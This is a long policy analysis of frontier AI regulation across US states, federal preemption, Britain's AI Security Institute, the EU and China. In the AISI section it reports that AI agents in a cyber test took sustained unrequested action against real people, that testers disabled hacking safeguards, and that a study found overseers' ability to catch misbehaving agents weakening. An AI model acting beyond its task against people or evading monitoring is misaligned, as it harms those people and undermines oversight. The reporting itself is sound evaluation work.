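Congress could cancel the waivers by a simple majority under the Congressional Review Act because each one was a federal agency's decision. S.B. 53 does not depend on any federal decision, so Congress cannot use that Act against it. Overriding it would take an ordinary statute, which normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, or a clause in a budget bill, like the one senators removed in 2025. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) concludes that pre-emption will require bipartisan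 compromise.

Supporters of the state laws should therefore be wary of Hung's suggestion of waivers. If a federal AI law banned state rules but let an agency exempt California, California's AI law would be as vulnerable as its car standards. A federal minimum that states may exceed without permission would be much safer.

The state AI laws are also less dependent on one another than the state vehicle emissions standards were. When Congress cancelled California's waivers, the states that had adopted the same standards lost their legal basis for them too. If California repealed S.B. 53, New York's and Illinois's laws would remain law. A court ruling against one could still encourage challenges to the others because their wording is so similar.

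### Differences in industry and cost

The frontier laws cover only a few developers, most of them based in California, so voluntary cooperation would be more valuable than it was with cars. If Congress overrode the state laws but three or four leading developers kept following them, the rules would still apply in practice to most frontier models. But this concentration in California also gives the companies more influence over the state government, because the state has much more to lose if they leave than it did with carmakers based in Detroit or Japan.

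California's car standards also had powerful opponents outside the car industry. Fuel producers lose sales when cars burn less petrol, and their trade groups have fought the waivers for years. Jones Day reports that in June 2025 the Supreme Court allowed several fuel producers to challenge the waiver restored in 2022. By contrast, an AI developer's publication of a safety framework does not obviously reduce any other industry's sales.

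S.B. 53 also costs the companies it regulates much less than the cancelled electric car standard would have. Under that standard, a manufacturer selling 100,000 new cars in California in 2026 would have needed about 35,000 of them to be electric, before adjustments for credits. A developer covered by S.B. 53 mainly has to write, publish and follow documents, many of which it already had. It therefore has much less reason than carmakers had to spend money on getting the law repealed.

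The five carmakers that made agreements with California had already invested in cleaner vehicles and would have gained little by abandoning them. Complying with the state AI laws costs little, and a developer could stop publishing its framework at almost no expense. If the laws no longer applied, developers might therefore have weaker commercial reasons than the carmakers did to continue complying.

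However, cost does not fully explain which climate rules survived. California's carbon market withstood a direct federal challenge even though it imposes substantial costs on companies. Its survival suggests that not needing federal permission helped, though there are too few cases to be sure.

### The laboratory argument

Congress's reason for the car waiver also appears in the debate over AI. *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* argues that the idea of states as laboratories fails when one or two large states effectively set the rules for the whole country. A Lawfare article also objects to one state imposing its experiment on residents of other states, but it praises S.B. 53 for requiring regular review of the law's definitions.

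Congress accepted much of California's influence over car standards when it let other states adopt the California rules. To limit the burden on manufacturers, it required those states to copy the rules exactly. State AI laws face no such requirement, although the three frontier laws are similar enough that a developer can satisfy them all with one framework.

### Other precedents point the other way

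The climate cases show which methods an administration may use against state rules and where those rules are legally weak. But they can't show how likely the AI laws are to survive, because there are only a few cases, most of the federal attacks came under the same president, and a new AI statute could use language that courts have never interpreted. Just Security makes this last criticism of the White House's pre-emption proposal, which borrows the phrase "undue burden" from other areas of law.

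Airline deregulation is a less comforting precedent. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 barred states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services, and that ban is still in force. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the Act did not affect most state laws about aeroplanes, whereas the AI moratorium would have covered almost any state regulation of AI. The narrower pre-emption in the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act was closer in scope to the airline law.

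## The United Kingdom: testing without a frontier law

The United Kingdom left the EU in 2020, so the AI Act applies to British developers mainly when they sell into the EU. Parliament has passed no frontier AI law, and the government relies instead on the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release with the developers' permission. Developers cooperated for more than two years, until September 2026, when the White House asked two of them to hold back new models.

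### The promised bill

Labour won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In that month's King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws, Labour promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", and its list of planned bills included none on frontier AI.

Ministers had hoped to publish a bill before Christmas 2024. In February 2025 *The Guardian* reported that they had delayed it to stay in line with the Trump administration, and because they worried that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. In June the paper reported a further delay of at least a year so that ministers could write a broader bill that also covered copyright. In November 2026 *Guardrails for growth*, a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade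 Committee, found that the country still had no legislative framework for frontier AI.

### Paris and the new name

In February 2025 the United Kingdom joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris declaration on AI. Three days later it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Both decisions appeared to follow US policy.

The British government, however, gave a different reason for not signing. It said the declaration offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security, whereas Vance had come to Paris to talk about opportunity. The government may also have had another reason, since *The Guardian*'s account of the delayed bill suggests that ministers wanted to stay close to Trump that month.

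Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the renamed institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or free speech. Lutnick similarly narrowed the American institute's focus four months later. But AISI's publications, which are better evidence of its priorities than its name, show that it has continued to study loss of control.

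Britain has also made agreements with other governments and AI companies, but none gave the AI Security Institute (AISI) a legal right to see a model. In April 2024, Britain and the United States agreed that their institutes would test models together. The two countries promised more cooperation between the institutes in a wider technology deal in September 2025, but the United States suspended work on the deal that December. AISI has signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also announced an agreement with its Australian counterpart in May 2026 and a joint statement with Germany that June.

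### What the institute does

AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) told Parliament in the statement *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that AISI has more than 100 technical specialists. In 2025 the institute said its funding was about £66 million a year. Bloomberg has called it the world's best-funded government-backed AI body.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) relies on developers to give it access to their models, often before release. Its specialists test what a model can do and how easily they can get around its safeguards, then report their findings to the company, which decides how to respond. *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says AISI has tested more than 30 models since November 2023. Until that report, AISI had shared its results mainly within government and with the companies, so outsiders had little way to judge how useful the tests were. Cavanaugh and Camilleri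 (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released. Several other countries' institutes also use Inspect, AISI's free software for running tests.

AISI now publishes more, and two reports from December 2026 show what its access makes possible. One concerns hacking, which AISI tests with "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that imitated a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges, ending with Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted weaknesses. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed at every attempt, while the two later models named in the title succeeded in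 every run they completed.

GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the test network in all 12 attempts. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The testers had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. These conditions matter when estimating the danger to a real company, but less when comparing the results with April's, because the later models faced a harder network.

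The other report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), examines whether overseers can still catch an AI agent that does something undesirable. During its pre-release tests, AISI tracked the model properties that make this possible and found many of them weakening, some faster than it had expected. A study like this needs access to successive new models, so its evidence is incomplete when AISI cannot test some of them.

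During one of the AI Security Institute's (AISI) own cyber tests, AI agents with internet access took sustained action against real people that was not part of their task. AISI published a report on the incident in August 2026 and paused its riskiest cyber tests. It then tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests in real time and reconsidered their design. By October it could resume most of its evaluations, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Government testers evidently face the same containment problem as the companies, and a legal right to test more models would create more chances for containment to fail.

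### The interruption of September 2026

On September 24, 2026, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. An American official explained the request: "Because they're American companies". The official said that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

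Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI. It was the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

On October 11 the *Telegraph* reported that Washington had reversed its position and that American developers could again give AISI early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) described the change as a sign that the administration had softened towards international safety work. On October 12 Narayan told Parliament that the government had been negotiating with the companies and with Washington, and that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

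Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access, the time between the two news reports, but the interruption for Anthropic's models probably began earlier. It was short in either case, but companies that release a new model every month or two can launch one in that time without AISI having seen it.

### Testing capacity and legal power

The EU has the opposite combination of strengths.

| | AISI (UK) | AI Office (EU) |
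| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical staff | More than 100 | About 40 in the safety unit |
| Access to models | If the developer agrees | Can require it |
| Models not yet released | Often tests them | Disputed whether the AI Act covers them |
| Serious incidents | Developers have no duty to report them to AISI | Developers must report them |
| Dangerous models | Can advise the developer | Can restrict, withdraw or recall them |

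AISI's approach was faster while it lasted. AISI published its evaluation of Mythos Preview in April 2026, but the European Commission did not confirm its own agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos until the start of June. Speed matters because a developer can correct a fault much more easily before millions of people use the model, but the AI Office may not receive a developer's model report until the day of release.

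The AI Office has an advantage over AISI once a developer stops cooperating. If AISI concluded that a model was too dangerous to release and the developer disagreed, AISI could warn ministers or publish its findings, but it could not delay the launch. The Commons committee noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ". The Commission, by contrast, could order the company to restrict the model, if its small staff could establish that the model was dangerous.

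The AI Security Institute (AISI) doesn't need permission to test models whose weights anyone can download, but it can't start before release unless the developer helps. It found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI's early tests of closed models therefore also give the government some warning of what freely available models will soon be able to do.

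### The argument over legislation

The government's position shifted several times in the autumn of 2026. *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that a spokesperson said in September that ministers should not assume existing law would always be sufficient. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that Narayan then said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacks the power supply and data centres to build it and because copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers of the law firm CMS thought this was overstated. A company that trains on copied material without a licence risks a lawsuit from the owners, but the law does not forbid the training. Narayan's argument also does not cover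 a dangerous model that an American company trains in America and sells in Britain.

Two weeks later, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan said, "We will legislate wherever necessary." He had in mind the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as hospitals and power supplies. Ministers were considering using it to have AI incidents and near misses reported.

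The government then proposed an amendment to that bill that went further. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests and penalize those that refuse. Smith opposes the clause and complains that Parliament had almost no time to examine it. She says a developer could come under the bill as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. The power would be considerable, but it would apply only if an essential service relied on the model, so it would be a poor substitute for a right to test every frontier model before release.

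On December 6 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a frontier AI law altogether. He told the BBC that Britain might pass one and find it had "lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release, and said no country could pass such a law on its own. *The Guardian* reported that officials feared AISI could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created.

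Research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, cited by Smith, found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Smith blames regulation for the British delays, but they occurred without a frontier law. If the two markets were otherwise alike, the EU's additional rules, of which the AI Act is only one, would together account for the difference of about four percentage points. A modest British law therefore seems likely to cause little further loss of access to models, though a demanding one could cause more.

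Reynolds's argument about Britain's bargaining power is stronger. The EU and California have shown that a single jurisdiction can bind frontier developers by law, but the EU is a much larger market than Britain, and most of the developers are based in California. Britain is home to Google DeepMind, whose parent company is American, but the other companies it would have to regulate could launch their products there last.

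Another argument for testing without a statute is flexibility. Keir Starmer, prime minister until 2026, said in January 2025 that Britain would test and understand AI before regulating it. AISI replaced its hardest cyber test within months because models had become too capable for it, which would have been awkward if a statute had specified the test. Parliament could avoid that problem by giving AISI a right of access and letting it choose the tests.

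Supporters of legislation mostly argue that Britain should not depend on goodwill. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, listed ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of any statutory power to obtain a model, any duty to report incidents and any power to stop a release. California has at least partly filled some of the other gaps, such as protection for whistleblowers. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, has called for testing before release to become the norm, although companies could follow a norm without a law. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI should rely less on early access, and suggest it also help build up British testing companies and do more research on verification.

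The September interruption badly weakens the case for waiting. Ministers had held back a law partly to keep Washington's goodwill, and Washington interrupted AISI's access anyway. A British law might not have prevented this, since the Commerce Department could have used export controls to stop the companies from sharing their models, as it did with Fable in June. But a law that made access a condition of selling a model in Britain would have given the companies a commercial reason to press Washington for permission.

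Prime Minister Andy Burnham has promised to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to put AI "centre stage" and then to develop a global code. This fits Reynolds's view that no country can act alone, but it postpones binding rules again, and the United States and China would both have to agree to any code that bound the main developers.

### The limits of one comparison

Developers have submitted unreleased models to government testers in Britain without being legally required to, so a legal requirement isn't always necessary. The British case doesn't show how often developers would cooperate elsewhere, because few other governments could offer them more than 100 specialists or have such close security ties with Washington.

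It also doesn't show how developers would behave if no government regulated them. The companies AISI deals with have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025 and under California's law since January 2026. They have to test their models for those authorities anyway, so letting AISI test them takes little extra work. The period before August 2025 is a cleaner comparison, but British ministers were promising a law then, which gave the companies a reason to show that voluntary testing worked. If ministers now convince the companies that no law is coming, that reason will disappear, and AISI's access in 2027 will be a better test of goodwill than anything so far.

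## Whether the West can be treated as one actor

Britain does not fit the claim that China and the West traded places. Its government dropped the word "safety" in the same year as the US government, but its institute kept testing unreleased models. The claim depends on treating the US federal government as representative of the whole West. That is reasonable for treaties, which only the federal government can sign for the United States, but it is a poor assumption for the rules that bind developers, because those come from the European Union and US states.

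### Where a reversal appears

The table shows each actor's position in early December 2026.

| Actor | Language | Binding frontier law | Testing capacity | Enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US federal government | Winning a race; security | None | CAISI and the NSA, if developers agree | One export directive, withdrawn after 18 days |
| California, New York and Illinois | Safety, paired with innovation | California's in force; the others start in January 2027 | None of their own; private audits in Illinois from 2028 | California has sued OpenAI under older laws |
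| European Union | Safety, with more talk of competitiveness | In force since August 2025 | About 40 specialists, who can demand access | Requests for information; no fines |
| United Kingdom | Security | None | More than 100 specialists, if developers agree | No frontier rules to enforce |

An actor has reversed its position if it gave safety clearly less weight in late 2026 than two years earlier. No actor stopped testing models, but the US federal government and Britain both reversed their positions in what they said. The federal government also did so in law when Trump revoked the duty to report large training runs. The EU and the US states gave safety more weight in binding law than at the end of 2024, when no state had a frontier law and the EU's duties for general-purpose models had not begun.

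Even Washington's language has changed less than the new names suggest. Trump's AI Action Plan uses the word "security" 55 times, by CSIS's count, and its introduction calls for monitoring "emerging and unforeseen risks from AI".

The authorities in the table are not equally important, however. A Commerce Department order took two leading models off the market within hours, and no other authority listed has done anything comparable.

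*AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), by the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, also separates these actors. It sorts governments by how much control the state exerts over AI and how concentrated private power is. China combines strong state control with companies that effectively serve the state's goals. CERRE finds that Trump's policy has moved Washington closer to that model, while California and New York have kept roughly to Biden's approach. It places Britain among the "middle powers", with Canada, Japan and Singapore. On this account, Washington and Beijing have become more alike rather than traded places. The June export directive, issued a month after the paper appeared, fits this description well.

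### The case for a single West

Most leading developers are American, so a decision in Washington can affect their users everywhere. Chinese scholars have used this American lead to question Europe's influence. *The “Brussels Mirage” under the EU’s Digital Sovereignty Strategy* (Yu and Shu, 2026) cites figures showing that American companies released about 73% of the world's leading large models in 2025 and Chinese companies 15%. It argues that a government without strong technology of its own cannot spread its rules abroad, and that the "Brussels effect" is therefore turning into a mirage.

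Washington also controls exports. Suppose the EU's AI Office demands access to a new American model, and the Commerce Department then requires a licence before any foreigner can use it. The developer cannot obey both, so it must either refuse the AI Office and risk a fine or withdraw the model from Europe. Either way, European officials cannot test the model until Washington agrees. The directive of June 2026 came close to creating this conflict. It covered every foreigner, in principle including the European officials who had secured access to Mythos less than two weeks earlier. In September the White House interrupted Britain's testing by making a request to the companies, without issuing an order.

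The policy analyst Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues summarize, thinks countries without frontier developers should stop trying to constrain those who build the models. He argues that:

- the EU has repeatedly delayed parts of the AI Act, and enforcing it against frontier developers is politically fragile;
- international agreements cannot bind a US government that regards control of its own AI industry as a strategic necessity;
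- foreign technology rules worked when few people paid attention to them, and AI now attracts too much attention.

He wants these countries to govern how people use AI instead. If he is right, frontier safety depends on Washington's position and very little on European law.

His first point is only partly right, because the delays did not affect the frontier duties. It is not yet clear whether he is right that enforcement will prove fragile.

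Other writers treat the West as one actor because they want it to be one. In *What drives the divide in transatlantic AI strategy?*, published by the Atlantic Council, Chhangani and Kumar say that the United States and the EU have broadly similar goals, but worry that their differences will fragment "what should be a unified Western approach". By writing "should", they concede that the approach is not unified now.

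A choice of sources can also make the West look more American than it is. Lang and Zhang (2026), in *Research Trends of Artificial Intelligence Governance by Think Tanks in the West*, analysed 911 publications from seven institutions. Six are American, and the seventh, Bruegel in Belgium, supplied 28 publications (3%). Lang and Zhang find a consensus that AI competition will mainly be between the United States and China, which is unsurprising in such a heavily American sample. Western writers also use the United States to represent the West. *China's AI Policies*, a draft survey running to May 2026, compares China with the US federal government and discusses the states mainly in terms of their dealings with the federal government.

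### What a state can sign

The best argument for letting the federal government speak for the United States is constitutional. *Constitutional Limits on States’ Power over Foreign Affairs* (Congressional Research Service, 2022) explains that a state may never enter a "Treaty, Alliance, or Confederation" and may make an "Agreement or Compact" with a foreign government only if Congress consents.

In practice, states have more freedom than this suggests. The Supreme Court has held that agreements between states need Congress's consent only if they could increase the states' power in ways that encroach on federal authority. It has not decided whether the same test applies to agreements with foreign governments, but the court that upheld California's carbon market with Quebec thought it did. States rarely ask Congress for consent before signing agreements.

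California signed a memorandum on technology and climate with Denmark in August 2025 (California Governor's Office, *California and Denmark sign new partnership on climate, technology efforts*, 2025). Governor Newsom signed another, on clean energy, with Britain's energy secretary in London in February 2026. Trump called it "inappropriate" for the two sides to deal with each other (E&E News, *Trump derides Newsom and calls his UK deal 'inappropriate'*). A similar memorandum on AI could let California and EU officials compare methods for reviewing safety frameworks, but it could not commit New York or the United States as a whole to a limit on AI development.

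Federal diplomacy could also displace a state law. In 2003 the Supreme Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose policies they had sold in Europe in the Nazi era, because it undermined an agreement between the United States and Germany on settling such claims. S.B. 53 also requires disclosure, so if the United States agreed with China to keep certain information about AI risks confidential, the Justice Department could argue that the agreement overrides the state's publication requirements. It could not make that argument from an executive order that doesn't rest on an international agreement. Trump's reluctance to make such agreements on AI therefore protects the state laws from this challenge.

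### What Europe and the states control

US states and the EU can regulate American AI developers, as can the federal government. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, where California's attorney general can subpoena them and sue them in a local court. The EU's AI Office, in Brussels, has no general power to interview their staff. California may therefore be better placed than the EU to find out what happened during a test.

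University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* uses the term "New California Effect" for California's influence beyond its borders, and names S.B. 53 as one source. Dunne expects the three state laws to become a national standard in practice, because developers are likely to meet the strictest common rules wherever their customers live. The states would then represent American rules better than Washington does, at least while Congress passes nothing. However, Dunne also credits Trump's December 2025 order with narrowing AI laws in Utah, Texas and Colorado, so the states' independence has limits.

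OpenAI's lobbying shows that it takes several rule-makers seriously. In August 2025 it urged Newsom to align state rules with emerging global standards such as the EU's AI Act, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants California to Take the Lead in Setting a National Standard* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that a month later OpenAI welcomed S.B. 53 as a path towards harmonization with the federal government, and called such harmonization the most effective approach to AI safety. The company would evidently prefer one set of rules, but it did not assume that the federal government would write them.

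State and European officials also deal with each other directly. GMF's *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"* describes how state legislators from both American parties traveled to Paris and Brussels in December 2025 and met members of the European Parliament and Commission staff. S.B. 53 also formally allows for foreign influence. According to the California Governor's Office (2025), the state's technology department must consider international standards when it recommends changes to the law each year.

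Europe's main source of power is access to its market. A developer that leaves the EU escapes the AI Act but loses its European customers, and an American company forced out by an export order would lose those sales too. Market access seems to matter even to Meta, which rejected the Code of Practice but still told the Commission about its Muse agent in advance. Yu and Shu argue persuasively that Europe's AI industry is weak, but the Act's duties apply whether or not the developer is European. Their argument is stronger against other countries copying EU law than against American companies having to obey it in Europe.

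Summit statements affect developers much less than laws do. Vance's refusal to sign the Paris declaration did not remove any of OpenAI's duties under the AI Act, and signing it would not have added any. The declaration is better evidence of what governments wanted to be seen supporting than of what developers must do.

### Europe's turn to competitiveness

European leaders have also begun to talk about AI as a race. At the end of November 2026, the EU's AI envoy said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). Large European companies, including Airbus, ASML, Mistral AI and Siemens Energy, had already called for a pause in parts of the AI Act in July 2025.

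The 2026 amendments responded to some of that pressure. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) presented them as part of a "simplification agenda to boost Europe's competitiveness". AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal May 2026* (2026) reports that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, intervened personally to seek an exemption for industrial AI. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the Parliament adopted the package on June 16 by 423 votes to 57, while 174 members, more than a quarter of those who took part, abstained.

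The result disappointed people on both sides. The European consumer organization BEUC complained that it rolled back protections, while CCIA, a technology trade group, called it a "missed opportunity" for real simplification. Raposo, who considers the Act's high-risk rules excessive, dismissed the changes as "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), and in her view they only gave Brussels more time.

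Her criticism helps to answer the claim that Europe followed Washington. Trump and the EU both used the language of competition, but they made opposite decisions about frontier models. Trump revoked the main federal duty on frontier developers, while the EU delayed other rules but began enforcing its frontier duties less than two months after the Parliament's vote. The EU's position could change if European leaders came to blame the frontier duties for Europe's slow progress, but so far they have complained mostly about the rules for high-risk systems.

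### How Chinese authors divide the West

Some Chinese authors advise Beijing to exploit the division in the West. In *U.S.-Europe artificial intelligence regulatory cooperation, divergence, and China’s “window of opportunity”*, Mei, Zeng and Zhan (2025) describe an American model of "strong development" and a European one of "strong governance". They put Britain in a separate category because it rejected the AI Act's comprehensive approach. The "window of opportunity" in the title is an economics term for a period of change in which a latecomer can overtake the leader.

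The article recommends that China work with American technology companies to promote self-regulation in opposition to EU standards. It also recommends that China and the EU recognize each other's safety rules, and suggests that China offer Europe technology in return for access to its market. This advice makes sense only if the West is not one actor. Yet the article also refers to technological containment by "the US and the West" as a single threat, even though it doubts that Europe will fully cooperate with American restrictions.

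An essay by Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, published in *Global AI Innovative Governance* (2026), also treats the West sometimes as two actors and sometimes as one. It contrasts strict EU rules with a looser US federal approach, but describes a single set of "Western value systems" when it turns to ethics. Neither usage is necessarily wrong, since Europeans and Americans may share ideas about individual rights and still disagree about how to regulate a model.

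Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026) that Washington has shifted from governance towards strategic competition, but she does not say the same of Europe. Her argument for cooperation does not depend on the claim that the whole West has abandoned safety.

### Whether China should be divided too

It would be unfair to credit the West with everything its most cautious legislators do while judging China by one average. China has several bodies that deal with AI safety, and Zhang and colleagues describe how different they are:

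- The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, requires developers of public services that could influence opinion to pass a security assessment and register their models. The models must uphold "core socialist values", among other things.
- TC260, the standards committee, writes guidance on catastrophic risks that binds nobody.
- A government research academy, CAICT, tested 15 models that write code and rated two as high risk.
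- Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a model safety framework in July 2025. Its "yellow lines" are early warnings, and crossing a "red line" can lead to limits on a model's development or release.
- Companies have made voluntary safety commitments, and five more joined when the text was updated in July 2025. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability, but it has not published the results.

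The association that serves as China's counterpart to an AI safety institute is another distinct group. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, trace it to leading figures in Chinese AI and expect it to face "substantial domestic challenges". Its creation shows that influential people in China take frontier risks seriously, but it is weaker evidence of what the government will require.

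Chinese cities are harder to treat as separate actors. Shanghai's government supports the Fudan University centre behind the series in which Li Yan's essay appeared, but the series' stated aim is to advance a Chinese approach to AI governance. There is no public example of a Chinese city defying Beijing over frontier safety as California has defied Washington.

Chinese companies also have less independence from the state. Agenda Pública, a Spanish policy publication, argues that the alignment between Chinese AI companies and the state gives Beijing an advantage over a "more plural and often internally contested" Europe in negotiations. CERRE likewise regards Chinese companies as instruments of state policy. Both may underestimate commercial disagreements that stay private, but neither gives an example of a company refusing a government demand.

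A body can sensibly count as a separate actor if it can make binding rules that a higher authority cannot easily cancel. The EU and the United Kingdom meet this test. California does too, because normally only Congress or a court can displace its law. The Cyberspace Administration of China makes binding rules, but China's central leadership can change them. It is therefore reasonable to treat China as one actor when discussing who makes binding rules for developers, though it should be divided when discussing who cares about catastrophic risk or who does the research.

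Treating China as several actors does not make the reversal claim hold. The Chinese bodies most concerned with catastrophe mostly issue guidance, while the regulator with binding powers concentrates on content and security. The Chinese word *anquan* also covers both safety and security. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that China's understanding of safe AI differs from the emerging one elsewhere "in fundamental ways". Counting official references to "AI safety" in Beijing and Washington may therefore compare two different subjects.

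### Speaking, binding and signing

The reversal claim does not describe the West even at international meetings, where it is most plausible because the federal government represents the United States and the states have no seat. The Russian International Affairs Council interpreted the February 2025 Paris summit as a split between "Anglo-Saxon" countries and continental Europe, since only the United States and Britain stood apart from the emerging consensus. That division correctly groups Britain with the United States then, but it also groups California with the federal government it opposes.

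The gap between Washington and Brussels has since become more explicit. Arab News' *Global AI governance at a crossroads* describes the United States as accepting voluntary coordination but resisting shared constraints after the 2026 New Delhi summit. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Trump called existential risk from AI a "hoax", while the EU backed a proposal for an international body to monitor AI safety. Finland and Norway led the proposal, and 20 other countries signed it. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner, promised to keep seeking an agreement despite American resistance.

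Official speeches leave out part of the American debate, too. Business Report's *The US and China diverge*, summarizing *The New York Times*, says that American companies, their employees and policymakers increasingly discuss ways to slow AI development or shut down powerful systems. China, by contrast, has generally regarded AI as manageable. On this evidence, regardless of what the White House said, concern about losing control may have grown faster in the United States than in China during 2026.

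The US federal government's position is a poor guide to the rules an AI developer must follow in the West. The developer's lawyers have to read the AI Act and S.B. 53, and from January the New York and Illinois laws as well. No federal statute imposes a comparable list of duties. Britain has no such statute either, so on this question it resembles the US federal government, although it is much more committed to testing.

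The president would have to negotiate any agreement that limited American developers, and a formal treaty would need two-thirds of the Senate. By late November, Brussels was hoping for a global deal after the midterm elections, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Democrats' victory gives them more influence over legislation, but Congress still cannot negotiate in Trump's place.

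Some useful cooperation requires much less. The Carnegie Endowment sees two purposes for talks between Washington and Beijing: making AI systems in both countries safer, and helping each country understand the other's safety practices. California's law already helps China understand American practices, because Chinese officials can read the frameworks that American developers must publish. The proposed monitoring body could also begin without the United States, but it would need developers' cooperation to examine the most capable models before release, and Washington has already shown in Britain that it can interrupt such cooperation.
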